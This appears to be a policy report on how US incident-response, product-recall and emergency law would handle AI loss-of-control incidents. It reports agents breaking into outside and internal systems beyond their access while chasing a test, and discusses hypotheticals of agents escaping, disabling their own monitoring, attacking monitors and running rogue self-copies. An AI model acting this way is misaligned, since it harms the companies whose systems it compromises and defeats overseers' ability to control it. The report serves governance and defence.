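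An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. This excludes actions caused by prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads, or by a backdoor that someone deliberately built into the model. These events still count as cyber incidents, because Raunak and Cihon list prompt injection among those that the JCDC definition covers. The argument about permissions doesn't apply to them because an attacker has no lawful authority.

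The ten practices ask organisations that train or evaluate agents to do the following:

1. Set up technical controls on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses. Agents should have as little access as the task allows and should reach the internet only through a monitored gateway.
2. Prepare people and procedures, with drills, severity scores, outside auditors and a risk assessment before work starts.
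3. Monitor the model, the software around it, the host machine and the network, and place decoys that reveal an agent outside its bounds.
4. Test the monitors and keep agents away from them, bearing in mind that a model's output may contain an attack on the monitor.
5. Preserve evidence, have people verify the key facts and cross-check them with models from a different family.
6. Shut down undesired activity, and have a shutdown policy for cases where a monitor fails or something tampers with it.
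7. Verify containment before restarting. After an incident in training, the recovery should not reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect.
8. Notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised, including those that were not its final target, and give their responders timelines and transcripts.
9. Notify the government.
10. Share information with the public.

Legally required reports come first, followed by voluntary reports to CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. The voluntary reports cover both control incidents and near-misses, and should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, rather than only list the systems it compromised. The practices don't give either recipient the power to demand a report or order a shutdown.

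National Law Review expects the definitions to spread anyway, through contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. It also expects the practices to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably. Ignoring them would then cost a company more, but only after something had gone wrong.

#### Criticisms of the practices

The security executive writing in TechRadar objects that the document addresses developers and largely neglects their victims. The agencies wrote the practices mainly for training and evaluating agents, and none of the outside organisations affected in 2026 was doing either when it was hit. He argues that victims should report such events as cyber incidents. He also notes that the recommended monitoring leaves out the accounts, permissions and access tokens an agent acts through in everyday use. When an agent does damage with permissions it was given, records of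 their use may be the best independent evidence of what it did.

Another criticism comes from an expert at BeyondTrust, a company that sells identity security. He argues that responders will struggle to separate instructed from uninstructed actions because, during the incident, they have an identity, a set of permissions and a log of actions, but usually don't know the agent's intent. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises his article, which BeyondTrust sponsored.

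Both critics work for companies that sell products or services in this area, but the events at Hugging Face support their argument. Only OpenAI had the information needed to recognise a control incident, so Hugging Face could report only an intrusion until OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents several days later. Waiting for the correct label before choosing a lead agency would lose those days. It would be safer to let the cyber agencies start and bring in AI specialists as soon as anyone suspects that there is no human attacker.

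Anthropic's break-ins show another weakness in the word "uninstructed". If an operator tells a model to attack a supposedly simulated company that turns out to be real, the operator has arguably directed the attack by mistake. The victim has plainly suffered a cyber incident, but the developer might conclude that it had no control incident to report.

### NIST's planned guidance for AI failures

NIST had begun to separate attacks on AI from failures of AI at a workshop on 14 May 2026, where Raunak and Cihon proposed two categories. An "AI cybersecurity incident" is an attack on an AI system, such as stealing a model, poisoning its training data or feeding it malicious inputs. An "AI-induced incident" is one in which an AI's development, use or malfunction causes harm. Their examples of malfunction include reward hacking, where a system finds a way to score well without doing what its developers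 wanted, and operational failures in critical infrastructure.

AI-induced incidents include cases in which criminals use a model to plan an attack, which control incidents do not. But an AI-induced incident must involve harm, and Raunak and Cihon suggested that NIST might limit the category to harm to national security and public safety. If an agent disabled its own monitoring and was caught before it caused harm, that would be a control incident but not an AI-induced one, even though anyone trying to prevent a loss of control would want to hear about it early.

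NIST Internal Report 8621, which summarises the workshop, applies the same distinction to the planned revision of SP 800-61, in which Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents and a possible Part B would cover misuse and malfunction. MeriTalk reports that the road map sets no deadlines. If NIST publishes only Part A, the main federal guide would still not cover an agent acting within its permissions, unless NIST broadened the idea of a cyber incident to include it.

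Workshop participants also thought established methods might work badly for agents. Disconnecting one infected computer is a standard way to contain an intruder, but an agent may act through many connected services at once. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* lists "authorization-scoped containment" among the areas that need work, meaning responders would cut off everything an agent has permission to use. An agent may also behave differently the second time, which makes it hard for investigators to reproduce what went wrong. Japan AISI, the government's AI safety institute, similarly finds that frameworks such as SP 800-61 do not adequately address uncontrollable abnormal behaviour. It warns that responders who can't tell how far an incident extends may shut down far more than they need to.

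### Applying the definitions to the four cases

Assuming no attacker is involved, the table shows whether each definition fits the facts of the four cases, regardless of whether it binds the organisation concerned.

| Definition | Escape case | Permissions case | In-house case | Copies case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 U.S.C. 3552(b)(2) | Yes | Yes, if the action breaks a law or policy | Yes, if the action breaks a law or policy | Yes, for the unauthorised copying |
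| 6 U.S.C. 650 | Yes | Disputed | Yes, if the model takes access that nobody gave it | Yes for the copying; doubtful for the running copies |
| CIRCIA | Yes, if the effects are substantial | Disputed | As under 6 U.S.C. 650, if the effects are substantial | As under 6 U.S.C. 650, if the effects are substantial |
| Directive 41 | Yes | Yes for deleting records; doubtful for moving money | Yes, if it endangers systems or data | Yes for the copying; doubtful for the running copies |
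| JCDC playbook | Only if the agent endangers an AI system or one that depends on AI | Disputed, and only for such systems | Yes, if it endangers such a system without authority | Yes, for the copying |
| Control incident (October 2026) | Yes, if uninstructed | Yes, if significant | Yes, if significant | Yes for the escape; unclear once the copies have no operator |
| AI-induced incident (May 2026) | Yes, if it causes harm | Yes, if it causes harm | Only if it causes harm | Yes, if it causes harm |

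The escape case is the easiest to classify, but CIRCIA would require the victim to report the incident, even though the developer knows far more about the agent. The developer would have to report only if the agent also did substantial damage to the developer's own systems.

A company can suffer a cyber incident caused by its own model. When OpenAI's agents took administrator-level control of an internal service in July, they exceeded the access they had been given, so the takeover was unauthorised even though OpenAI owned both the agents and the service. Under CISA's 2024 proposal, CIRCIA would cover most companies in critical infrastructure sectors that are too large to count as small businesses. A big AI developer could be covered through the information technology sector, but an internal takeover that its staff quickly reversed might not be substantial enough to report.

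An incident in which an AI copies itself becomes harder to classify as it gets more dangerous. Copying secret model weights out of a developer's systems breaches their confidentiality, so it is a cyber incident. The copies might then pay to rent servers and use them normally. The cloud companies' systems would be working as designed, so there might be no new incident to declare unless the copies attacked something. If the developer had already published the weights, even the copying would not breach confidentiality. The definition of a control incident also fits the copies poorly, because it depends on limits set by an operator and they no longer have one.

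The clearest gap in reporting arises when an AI agent acts within its permissions. If a private company's agent made a series of damaging payments that it was permitted to make, CIRCIA might not require a report to CISA, and a report to CAISSI would be voluntary. The October practices may also apply to companies that use agents in their daily business, but those companies are not the main audience. Banks must separately tell their federal regulator about serious computer-security incidents within 36 hours. That rule does not mention lawful authority, but it requires actual harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information, so a payment that the system processed correctly might also fall outside it.

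## What United States cyber agencies may do, and to whom

If the US government treats a loss-of-control incident as a cyber incident, Presidential Policy Directive 41 determines which federal agencies respond. It names a lead agency for each of three kinds of work, but puts nobody in command of all three. The agencies can give orders within the federal government, but with a private AI company they mostly depend on its consent or a judge's approval.

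### The division of labour in Directive 41

The White House's *Presidential Policy Directive -- United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) divides the federal response into three lines of effort, which run at the same time:

- Threat response means investigating the incident, working out who caused it, linking it to related incidents and finding ways to disrupt the threat. The Justice Department leads this work, mainly through the FBI.
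- Asset response means giving technical help to the owners of affected systems and identifying others at risk. The Department of Homeland Security leads it through a centre whose work now belongs to CISA.
- Intelligence support means gathering and analysing what the government knows about the threat. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads it.

An official message quoted by Government Technology compared a cyber incident to an arson, in which asset responders are the firefighters and the FBI's job is to find the arsonist.

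A private company that suffers an incident runs its own response, and federal responders generally let it decide how to notify the public and other affected companies. This makes sense when the company is only a victim, but an AI developer may also be the source of the incident. OpenAI was both when its agents took over one of its internal services in early July, so this rule would have left it to decide whether to warn others about its own model.

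The directive also provides for a Cyber Unified Coordination Group when a cyber incident is significant, meaning that it is likely to cause demonstrable harm to interests such as national security, the economy or public safety. The group brings together the three lead agencies and, where relevant, the agencies responsible for affected industries. Senior White House committees can set one up, as can any two agencies that usually take part in those committees. The FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence formed one in December 2020, after hackers compromised software from the company SolarWinds.

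The group doesn't give its members new powers, and each agency keeps control of its own staff and equipment. The closest thing to a lead agency for a significant cyber incident is therefore a committee. Disputes go to the Cyber Response Group at the White House. The president's cybersecurity coordinator or an equivalent successor chairs it, according to *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (Obama, 2016). The first Trump administration abolished the coordinator's post in 2018.

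The directive requires the first US federal agency that learns of a cyber incident to rapidly notify the other relevant agencies. This would help with delays like the one in Australia, where the national coordinator heard about the Medicare breach nine days after OpenAI's email. However, the rule applies only if the agency recognises the event as a cyber incident, and it places no duty on the developer.

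### The severity scale and the "black"-level plan

The National Cyber Incident Response Plan, published in 2016, explains how agencies should carry out the directive. CISA released a draft update in December 2024 and later extended the public comment period to 14 February 2025 (CISA, 2024). The planning team, which included 60 organisations, was then due to meet before the update went for federal approval (CISA, *An Update on the National Cyber Incident Response Plan*, 2024). The government does not appear to have published a final version.

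In November 2026 Newsweek reported that the United States had drawn up plans for a catastrophic cyberattack at the "black" level, the highest on the plans' severity scale. The plans were not new, and *ΗΠΑ: Πώς θα αντιδράσουν σε κυβερνοεπίθεση επιπέδου «Black»*, in the Greek newspaper Oikonomikos Tachydromos (2026), traces them to the 2016 plan and the 2024 draft. Snyder's *The U.S. Government Has Developed A Plan For A Catastrophic Level 5* reproduces a passage in which Newsweek attributed the arrangements to the "draft update".

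| Level | Meaning | Effect under the 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|
| 0, white | Unconfirmed or insignificant | None |
| 1, green | Unlikely to have wider effects | None |
| 2, yellow | May have wider effects | The plan starts to apply |
| 3, orange | Likely to have a measurable effect on, for example, public safety or the economy | The event is a significant cyber incident, and the full coordinating structures usually apply |
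| 4, red | Likely to have serious effects | As level 3 |
| 5, black | Imminent threat to critical infrastructure, government stability or lives | As level 3 |

Reaching severity level 5 doesn't give the cyber agencies new powers over private companies. Under CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update Public Comment Draft* (2024), the plan is voluntary for everyone outside the federal government. Agencies in the Cyber Response Group agree on the severity level, and the National Security Council decides if they can't agree.

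The plan also covers only the cyber part of an incident. If an AI agent got into a power company's control systems and caused a blackout, the Cyber Unified Coordination Group would handle the intrusion. A separate group, working under the general rules for domestic emergencies, would usually coordinate help for people without electricity.

### What the agencies can order and what they can only offer

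| Power | Whom it binds | What it can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency directive from CISA | Federal civilian agencies | Disconnecting or changing a system |
| CISA subpoena about a vulnerable system | Companies that can identify the owner, such as internet providers | Finding out whom to warn |
| CISA subpoena about an unreported incident | Companies covered by CIRCIA, once its rule takes effect | Obtaining information |
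| Technical help from CISA | Nobody | Containment, if the system's owner asks for help |
| Declaration of a significant incident by the Secretary of Homeland Security | Nobody outside the federal government | Extra money and closer coordination |
| FBI search warrant, approved by a judge | Owners of the computers it covers | Collecting evidence and, in some cases, removing malicious software |

CISA's strongest power is to issue emergency directives. Under 44 U.S.C. 3553, these can require a federal civilian agency to take any lawful action on its systems, including those contractors run for it, to deal with a substantial threat. In December 2020, for example, CISA told agencies to disconnect the compromised SolarWinds products.

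CISA can use this power even if no human is behind the threat. In the permissions case, if a federal agency's AI agent started deleting case files, CISA could order every civilian agency to disconnect the same product. It couldn't give that order to a bank using the product or to the company that made it. The power also doesn't cover military and intelligence systems, which have their own response organisations.

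CISA can use subpoenas to get information but not to stop an activity. Since 2021 it has been able to subpoena the identity of a system's owner when it finds a security weakness in what appears to be critical infrastructure and can't tell whom to warn. Under CIRCIA, if CISA believes that a covered company has failed to report an incident, it can also ask the company for information, then issue a subpoena if it gets no adequate answer within 72 hours. The Justice Department can then take the company to court. But CISA was still finalising the reporting rule in September 2026, according to *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026).

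CISA helps most private companies only when they ask. The draft plan repeatedly describes CISA's assistance as available "upon request". CISA could have sent specialists to Hugging Face in July if the company had asked, but it had no general power to inspect OpenAI's test environment or order OpenAI to shut it down.

The Secretary of Homeland Security can also declare a significant incident under the Cyber Response and Recovery Act. The Secretary must first consult the National Cyber Director and find that other available resources are likely to be insufficient. CISA then coordinates federal agencies' asset response and can spend money from a dedicated fund. The declaration lasts up to 120 days and is renewable. It would be useful if many organisations needed help at once, but it wouldn't let anyone enter a company's network or switch off its model.

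The FBI can act without a computer owner's consent if a judge approves. Since 2016 the federal rules of criminal procedure have let a judge issue one warrant to remotely search damaged computers in five or more judicial districts, as part of an investigation into criminal computer damage. After a court in Texas gave approval in April 2021, the FBI deleted malicious software from hundreds of computers running Microsoft's Exchange email program without first asking the owners. The software had given hackers remote access to the computers.

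In the escape case, a similar operation might remove programs an agent had left on other organisations' computers. But the agent could keep attacking, because the model would still be running at its developer.

### Where the powers assume a human attacker

The directive's opening paragraph lists malfunction and human error among the dangers to computers. But it gives the FBI the lead on threat response because a foreign government could often be behind a significant incident, or the incident could affect national security in another way. The 2016 severity scale includes a column for an incident's "intended consequence", such as stealing information or causing physical damage. It isn't clear what an official should enter there for an AI agent that was trying to get the answers to a test.

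Under CISA's draft plan, threat responders are to identify the people responsible, prosecute them and disrupt their operations. These tasks work differently when the attacker is a misaligned model.

Attribution, which the FBI uses to determine which human attackers to pursue, would still be valuable when the attacker is a misaligned model, because it identifies the company that can switch the model off. An investigator who traced the Hugging Face attack to OpenAI on 16 July could have alerted the company three days before its own monitoring did.

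An indictment needs a defendant, and lawyers disagree about whether anyone at OpenAI had the knowledge that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires. The Treasury's cyber sanctions block the property of foreign people and organisations, so they don't apply to a US developer. Neither indictments nor sanctions would change what a model does next, though they could make developers more careful, but only over months or years.

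Disruption is the hardest task to apply to an AI loss-of-control incident. Its goal in the draft is for the threat actor's capabilities to be "degraded or destroyed". If the threat actor is a model on its developer's own servers, that means taking those servers offline or deleting the model. A cooperative developer can do either faster than the FBI could.

If the developer refused, the FBI could ask for a warrant to seize the servers, even if the developer wasn't a suspect. The FBI would need probable cause to believe that the servers contained evidence of a crime or that someone had used them to commit one. That is easier to show while the attacker is unknown, because most break-ins have a person behind them. Once the developer explains that its own model did it and that nobody gave the order, the FBI knows which machines to switch off but may have a weaker case for a warrant.

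A developer that keeps running a model after learning that it is breaking into other companies would have a much harder time claiming innocence, because refusing to stop it would be evidence of intent. Agencies would find it harder to act when a developer honestly disputes that its model is responsible, or when there is no outside victim. If an AI agent disables its own monitoring inside the developer's systems, nothing resembling a crime may have occurred, so the FBI would have little to investigate and CISA would have to wait for an invitation.

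In the case of rogue AI copies, investigators could ask cloud companies to close the copies' accounts. Many companies would probably agree, since rogue copies are bad for business. But the FBI's power to clean up damaged computers is poorly suited to copies that are paying for their servers and haven't damaged them. The government would need other countries' help with copies abroad. The draft plan also allows US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, to help defend against overseas threats in limited circumstances.

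### Containment works whatever the motive

One could argue that none of this matters much in an emergency. Responders can block an agent's traffic, cancel its credentials and isolate the machines it has reached without knowing why it is attacking. The cyber agencies already know how to help with this, and a new AI agency would need years to build the same skills.

The BeyondTrust expert whose article Lebanon24 summarised makes a version of this argument. He thinks responders to any incident should first ask whose credentials the attacker used. In access records, a misled or compromised AI agent looks like a hijacked software account, except that it acts faster. CISA similarly found that AI tools don't change the weaknesses attackers exploit or the techniques they use, MeriTalk reported. The White House's AI Action Plan, quoted by Raunak and Cihon, also calls for adding AI incidents to existing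 response procedures instead of creating new ones.

This is a good reason for the cyber agencies to start work immediately, but mainly to help the victims. CISA could have helped Hugging Face remove the agents while the model kept running at OpenAI. To contain a model at its source, the agencies need the developer's cooperation or a power to compel it, unless the president can use emergency powers over private networks.

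Even on the victims' side, containment can depend on people who don't know they are involved. The same expert cites an October case in which OpenCode, which makes an AI coding tool, found that some users' access keys for other AI services had leaked. Only the company that issued a key could cancel it, at the request of an account holder who might not know about the leak. Some users reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night.

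Speed is another problem. Research by the security company Elastic, reported by MeriTalk, found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection. An agency that must wait for an invitation or a warrant will usually act much later than that.

The agent's motive also matters more as the response goes on, because responders need it to decide whether other copies of the model are likely to do the same thing, or whether it is safe to restart. CISA's usual methods for removing an intruder wouldn't have shown which other OpenAI models to look for, a search that took the company itself nine days.

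### CISA's staffing and experience with AI

CISA has had to do its existing work with far fewer people. Its staff fell from about 3,300 in January 2025 to 2,389 in the latest count available in March 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Loses Workers as DHS Shutdown Drags On, Acting Director Says*. *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* (Bhakta, 2026) reported that the cuts included members of the red teams that simulate attacks to find weaknesses.

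A funding shutdown at the Department of Homeland Security further reduced CISA's capacity in early 2026. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, told Congress in March that only about 40% of staff were working and that the agency's ability to respond to new incidents might suffer. He said six technical experts had resigned in a single day.

The government has since changed course, though not consistently. In June, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said he wanted to recruit roughly 600 people over about a year, while the administration's budget proposed cutting nearly 900 more positions (MeriTalk, *Mullin: DHS Plans to Rebuild CISA Workforce*). By September, about 250 prospective employees were waiting for security clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

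The White House said in late November that CISA had added more than 200 people to critical roles and expected over 400 more in the coming months, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. If all the expected recruits arrive and few other staff leave, CISA will recover roughly two-thirds of the jobs it lost between January 2025 and March 2026, though the recruits won't immediately replace the experience of those who left.

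CISA has also lacked a permanent director for nearly 22 months. In November, President Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the security chief of the data-analysis company Palantir (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump nominates Palantir security chief Michael LoSapio to lead CISA*). An acting director has the same legal powers as a permanent one, but may find it harder to win an argument with the FBI or the White House about who should take charge.

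The agency has some experience with AI. Bhakta reported in June that it was helping to build a classified system for deciding which AI models are powerful enough to need government scrutiny. In June 2024 the JCDC, the agency's partnership with companies, ran the federal government's first tabletop exercise on AI security incidents. More than 50 specialists from government and industry spent four hours talking through an imaginary incident involving an AI-enabled system. A second exercise that September used a financial services scenario, and the JCDC drew on both for its voluntary playbook.

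Participants in the exercises practised sharing information and working with other organisations. Those skills would be useful in any of the four cases, but they depend on companies being willing to cooperate. CISA would need to prepare differently for a developer that refused to shut down its model, starting by finding an agency that could order the shutdown.

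## How far a product recall fits a misaligned AI system

Product regulators can order a company to stop selling something dangerous even if nobody has committed a crime. This makes a recall attractive for a misaligned AI system, which may do damage without an attacker or any intent by its developer. A recall suits a model that the developer has released to the public but still runs on its own servers. It is a poor fit for a model that never left the company or whose weights anyone can download. However, no US product regulator has clear authority to order a recall of a general-purpose model.

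### The elements of a recall

A recall has five elements:

- a product that someone has placed on a market;
- a defect in the product, or a failure to meet a required standard;
- a manufacturer, importer or seller who is responsible for it;
- a regulator with power over that class of product;
- a remedy, which may be repair, replacement, a refund or withdrawal from sale.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) regulates household goods in the United States. Section 15 of the Consumer Product Safety Act defines a "substantial product hazard" as a breach of a safety rule or a product defect, if it creates a substantial risk of injury to the public. A company must inform the CPSC immediately when it has information that reasonably supports the conclusion that its product has a defect that could create such a hazard. The CPSC can then order the company to stop distribution, warn the public,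 and repair, replace or refund the product.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is the lead agency for car recalls. The U.S. Code's *Notification of defects and noncompliance* requires a manufacturer to notify the government and the owners if it learns of a defect and decides in good faith that the defect affects vehicle safety. The Secretary of Transportation can also order a recall after hearing the manufacturer's arguments. *49 USC 30120* lets the manufacturer choose whether to repair the vehicle, replace it or refund the price.

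Each agency's power depends on the type of product. The CPSC's jurisdiction rests largely on the definition of "consumer product", as the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Product Safety Act* (2018) explains. The U.S. Code defines it as "any article" made or distributed for consumers to use at home, at school, in recreation or otherwise. The definition excludes articles that consumers don't customarily buy or use. It also excludes several specific categories, including vehicles, aircraft, drugs and medical devices.

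Dividing recall authority by class of product works for a toaster or a car, but the same general-purpose model could answer questions on a phone, give directions in a car and write code for a bank. NHTSA could make a carmaker fix the software in its cars, but the model would keep running everywhere else. No US agency has recall authority over AI models as a class.

The type of harm is another obstacle to a recall. Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, a "risk of injury" means a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness. The AI incidents of 2026 involved stolen credentials, non-public data and a false police tip. Even if OpenAI's agents had been consumer products, the CPSC would have struggled to show that breaking into Hugging Face put anyone at risk of injury.

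### A rollback in practice

OpenAI's withdrawal of a ChatGPT update in 2025 shows how quickly a developer can remove a hosted model, meaning one that runs on servers the developer controls. On 24 April OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, and completed the release the next day. The new version was sycophantic, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as single-mindedly pursuing human approval. It validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

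By Sunday, OpenAI knew something was wrong. That night, staff changed the model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took around 24 hours.

OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. This was a mild case of goal misspecification, with no attacker involved. The model did well in pre-release tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model.

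OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT‑4o update had four of the five elements of a recall. OpenAI had released the model to the public, the model's sycophancy was a fault by the company's own standards, OpenAI was responsible for it, and restoring the old version was the remedy. The fifth element, a regulator, was missing. OpenAI alone decided to withdraw the update and announced the decision in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

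A regulator might not have improved on OpenAI's response. OpenAI began the rollback three days after it finished the release, whereas the CPSC must normally offer a hearing before it orders a recall. The CPSC can skip the hearing if it has gone to court over an imminently hazardous product, and it can ask a judge to halt distribution while a case continues, but both routes take time to prepare. A regulator would matter more if the developer refused to act.

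The rollback also worked because OpenAI had an earlier version it trusted. After the Hugging Face break-in, by contrast, OpenAI had to suspect a whole family of models.

Governments can also force a withdrawal quickly, though the clearest example came under export controls, not product law. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US export control directive suspending foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says the company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

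The government lifted the controls on 30 June. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result a fragile truce. The dispute seems to have been about whether users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards rather than misalignment.

### What recall law does well

Vehicle law already treats software as something a manufacturer can recall. In an enforcement bulletin, NHTSA (2016) took the view that software and its later updates count as motor vehicle equipment. The remedy can also be software. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars over their Autopilot driver-assistance system and fixed them with an update sent over the internet.

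NHTSA can find a defect from a component's record of failures, without an engineering explanation. The same approach would help with AI, since developers often can't explain why a model behaved as it did. If the cause of a software hazard is known, NHTSA considers the software defective even if it has never failed on the road. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer that found its agents tended to escape because of a flaw in training would have to act before any of them escaped.

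The CPSC also urges companies to report even if they are unsure whether a defect exists, and not to wait for a serious injury. OpenAI, by contrast, waited weeks before it reported the Medicare breach.

The best argument for a recall is that it applies to the product itself, so it would protect organisations that the agent had not yet reached. CISA, by contrast, mostly helps one victim at a time.

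However, the recall system can delay warnings to other people at risk. The CPSC cannot publicly disclose a company's section 15 report unless the agency has filed a complaint, reached a settlement or published a safety finding, or the manufacturer agrees. If the same rule applied to loss-of-control incidents, other possible victims might hear nothing while the agency and the developer negotiated.

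### Is an unintended disposition a defect?

A developer might argue that its model can't be defective because no specification defines what the model should do in every situation. This argument is somewhat persuasive for manufacturing defects, where an item differs from its design, as a cracked brake does. Copies of a model normally have the same weights, so no copy is faulty in that sense.

The argument fails for design defects. Under the CPSC's (2019) interpretation, a product can be defective even if the company made it exactly to specification. One example is a garage fan that should switch on when carbon monoxide reaches a dangerous level, but doesn't. The cause is unknown, but the fan is still defective because people rely on it to remove the fumes. A misaligned agent is similar because its operator relies on it to stay within certain limits and it fails to do so, for reasons that may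 be unclear.

The developer's better argument is that the trait that makes the system dangerous also makes it useful. The CPSC doesn't consider a knife defective for being sharp, because a knife has to be sharp to work. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face because they were so persistent in trying to solve a test, and customers pay for agents that keep going when they meet an obstacle.

But the danger of a knife is obvious to the person holding it, while Hugging Face did not know that OpenAI was running a test. An agent can also be persistent without attacking other companies, if developers know how to train one trait without the other. If they don't, a regulator would have to weigh the value of the entire model against the risk, which is a much bigger decision than whether to recall a fan.

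Misaligned behaviour is also intermittent. Vehicle law can cover intermittent faults, because a defect requires only a "significant number of failures", which courts have interpreted as any number that isn't trivial. Courts also consider how severe the harm is and how often comparable parts fail. The UK AI Security Institute's figure of 10 runs in 122 would be hard to dismiss as trivial, although the rate may be lower in normal use, with every safeguard switched on.

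Developers sometimes provide a standard themselves. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave and explicitly discourages sycophancy, which made it easier to call the GPT-4o update faulty. But a developer can rewrite its own document, so a regulator could not rely on it for long.

The existing idea of a defect is broad enough to cover misalignment. The CPSC's criteria for a defect apply only under the Consumer Product Safety Act, so they would guide a new AI law rather than decide a case today.

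### Is a hosted model a product or a service?

Someone who uses a hosted model sends a request to the developer's computers and gets an answer back, but never receives the model itself. This looks more like a service than the sale of an "article", so a developer could argue that the CPSC has no authority over the model.

Like other mass-market products, a hosted model has the same design for millions of users. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies to go ahead. She treated its app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas or expressions in it. This was an early ruling by one trial court, and the judge did not interpret the Consumer Product Safety Act.

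The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, wants states to settle by law whether AI models are products. *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) offers a model bill that would designate frontier AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers. Such a law would make it easier for victims to sue, but it would not by itself put any agency in charge of ordering a recall.

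Another approach is to create narrower classes of AI product. Brookings' *From bans to recalls* argues that AI companion bots should need approval before they go on sale, and that recall is the most urgent tool because many are already available. These chatbots have a recognisable purpose and group of users, which makes them easier to regulate as a class. But recalling a companion bot might not affect the general-purpose model it runs on.

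### What there would be to recall

| Case | Is there a product on the market? | What could a recall achieve? |
|---|---|---|
| Escape case | Not if the model is still in testing | It could withdraw a released version, but might not stop the test |
| Permissions case | Yes, if the operator bought the agent or access to it | The developer could fix or disable the agent for every customer |
| In-house case | No | Nothing |
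| Copies case | Only if the developer had released the model | It could stop further distribution, but not the copies already running |

Product law is hardest to apply to a model used only in-house, because there is no customer to notify and no sale to stop. The introductory text of the EU AI Act partly accounts for this problem. It generally exempts models that a company uses purely for its own internal processes, but it would keep the relevant obligations for general-purpose models with systemic risk, the most capable class. The European Commission can have a general-purpose model withdrawn or recalled, but for an in-house model, a government needs a full shutdown, which stops training and every copy that the developer controls.

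If the weights are public, a recall could make the developer stop offering them and tell hosting sites to do the same, but it could not retrieve copies that people had already downloaded. Ordinary recalls have a milder version of this problem, because some owners never bring their cars in. Unlike a car, though, one set of weights can become thousands of running copies, with no owner to answer the recall notice.

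### What the Federal Trade Commission can do

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the closest thing the United States has to a product regulator for general-purpose models, because its main power, under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, is to stop unfair or deceptive practices by most businesses. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. It is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices.

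The FTC can count financial loss as substantial injury, so it could act in some cases that the CPSC could not. It might argue that a developer acted unfairly by releasing an agent without adequate safeguards, or deceived customers about how well it controlled the agent. The FTC would not need to show that anyone intended the harm.

The FTC has also obtained orders to delete models. In 2021 it accused Everalbum, which made a photo storage app, of misleading users about facial recognition. Everalbum agreed to delete the models it had built with users' photos. The FTC also alleged that a facial recognition system used by the pharmacy chain Rite Aid wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. In December 2023 Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance and agreed to delete the images it had collected and algorithms developed from them. Rite Aid is the closer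 precedent for misalignment because the case concerned the system's effects on people as well as the company's handling of data.

But Rite Aid had used the system from 2012 to 2020, so the order came about three years after the company stopped using it. The FTC normally has to investigate, bring a complaint, and then win or settle the case before it can impose an order. It also generally can't fine a company for violating section 5 unless the company has broken an earlier order or a specific rule. The FTC was investigating several AI developers by September 2026, but an investigation alone doesn't force a developer to shut down a model.

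The FTC's fastest option is to ask a federal court for a temporary restraining order or a preliminary injunction, which courts can grant within days in urgent fraud cases. An injunction could help against a developer that refused to withdraw a dangerous model, but the FTC would first need evidence that the company was breaking the law or about to do so. Section 5 doesn't require developers to report AI incidents, and the FTC has no technical response team to contain an agent while it prepares its case.

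In most incidents, responders should isolate the model and keep a secure copy before anyone deletes it, because deleting it first would destroy evidence.

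## United States emergency statutes and AI developers

A president who declares an emergency can act within hours, while the FTC and other regulators need evidence, and usually a hearing or a court order, before they can stop a company. But no federal emergency statute clearly lets the government order a US company to stop running an AI model. Most of these laws fund assistance, direct production or block foreign transactions. The Defense Production Act comes closest, because it lets the president decide how companies use their services and facilities, but no president has used it to shut down a model.

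| Statute | What triggers it? | Who declares? | What does it allow? | Whom can it bind? | What limits it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stafford Act | A major disaster, or an emergency that needs federal help | The president, usually after a governor asks | Money, supplies and federal staff | Federal agencies | No power over private companies |
| National Emergencies Act | Anything the president considers a national emergency | The president | Use of powers in other statutes | Depends on the other statute | Yearly renewal; Congress can end it, subject to a veto |
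| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | An unusual threat that comes largely from abroad | The president | Investigating and blocking transactions | Anyone under US jurisdiction | Needs a foreign interest; exempts informational materials |
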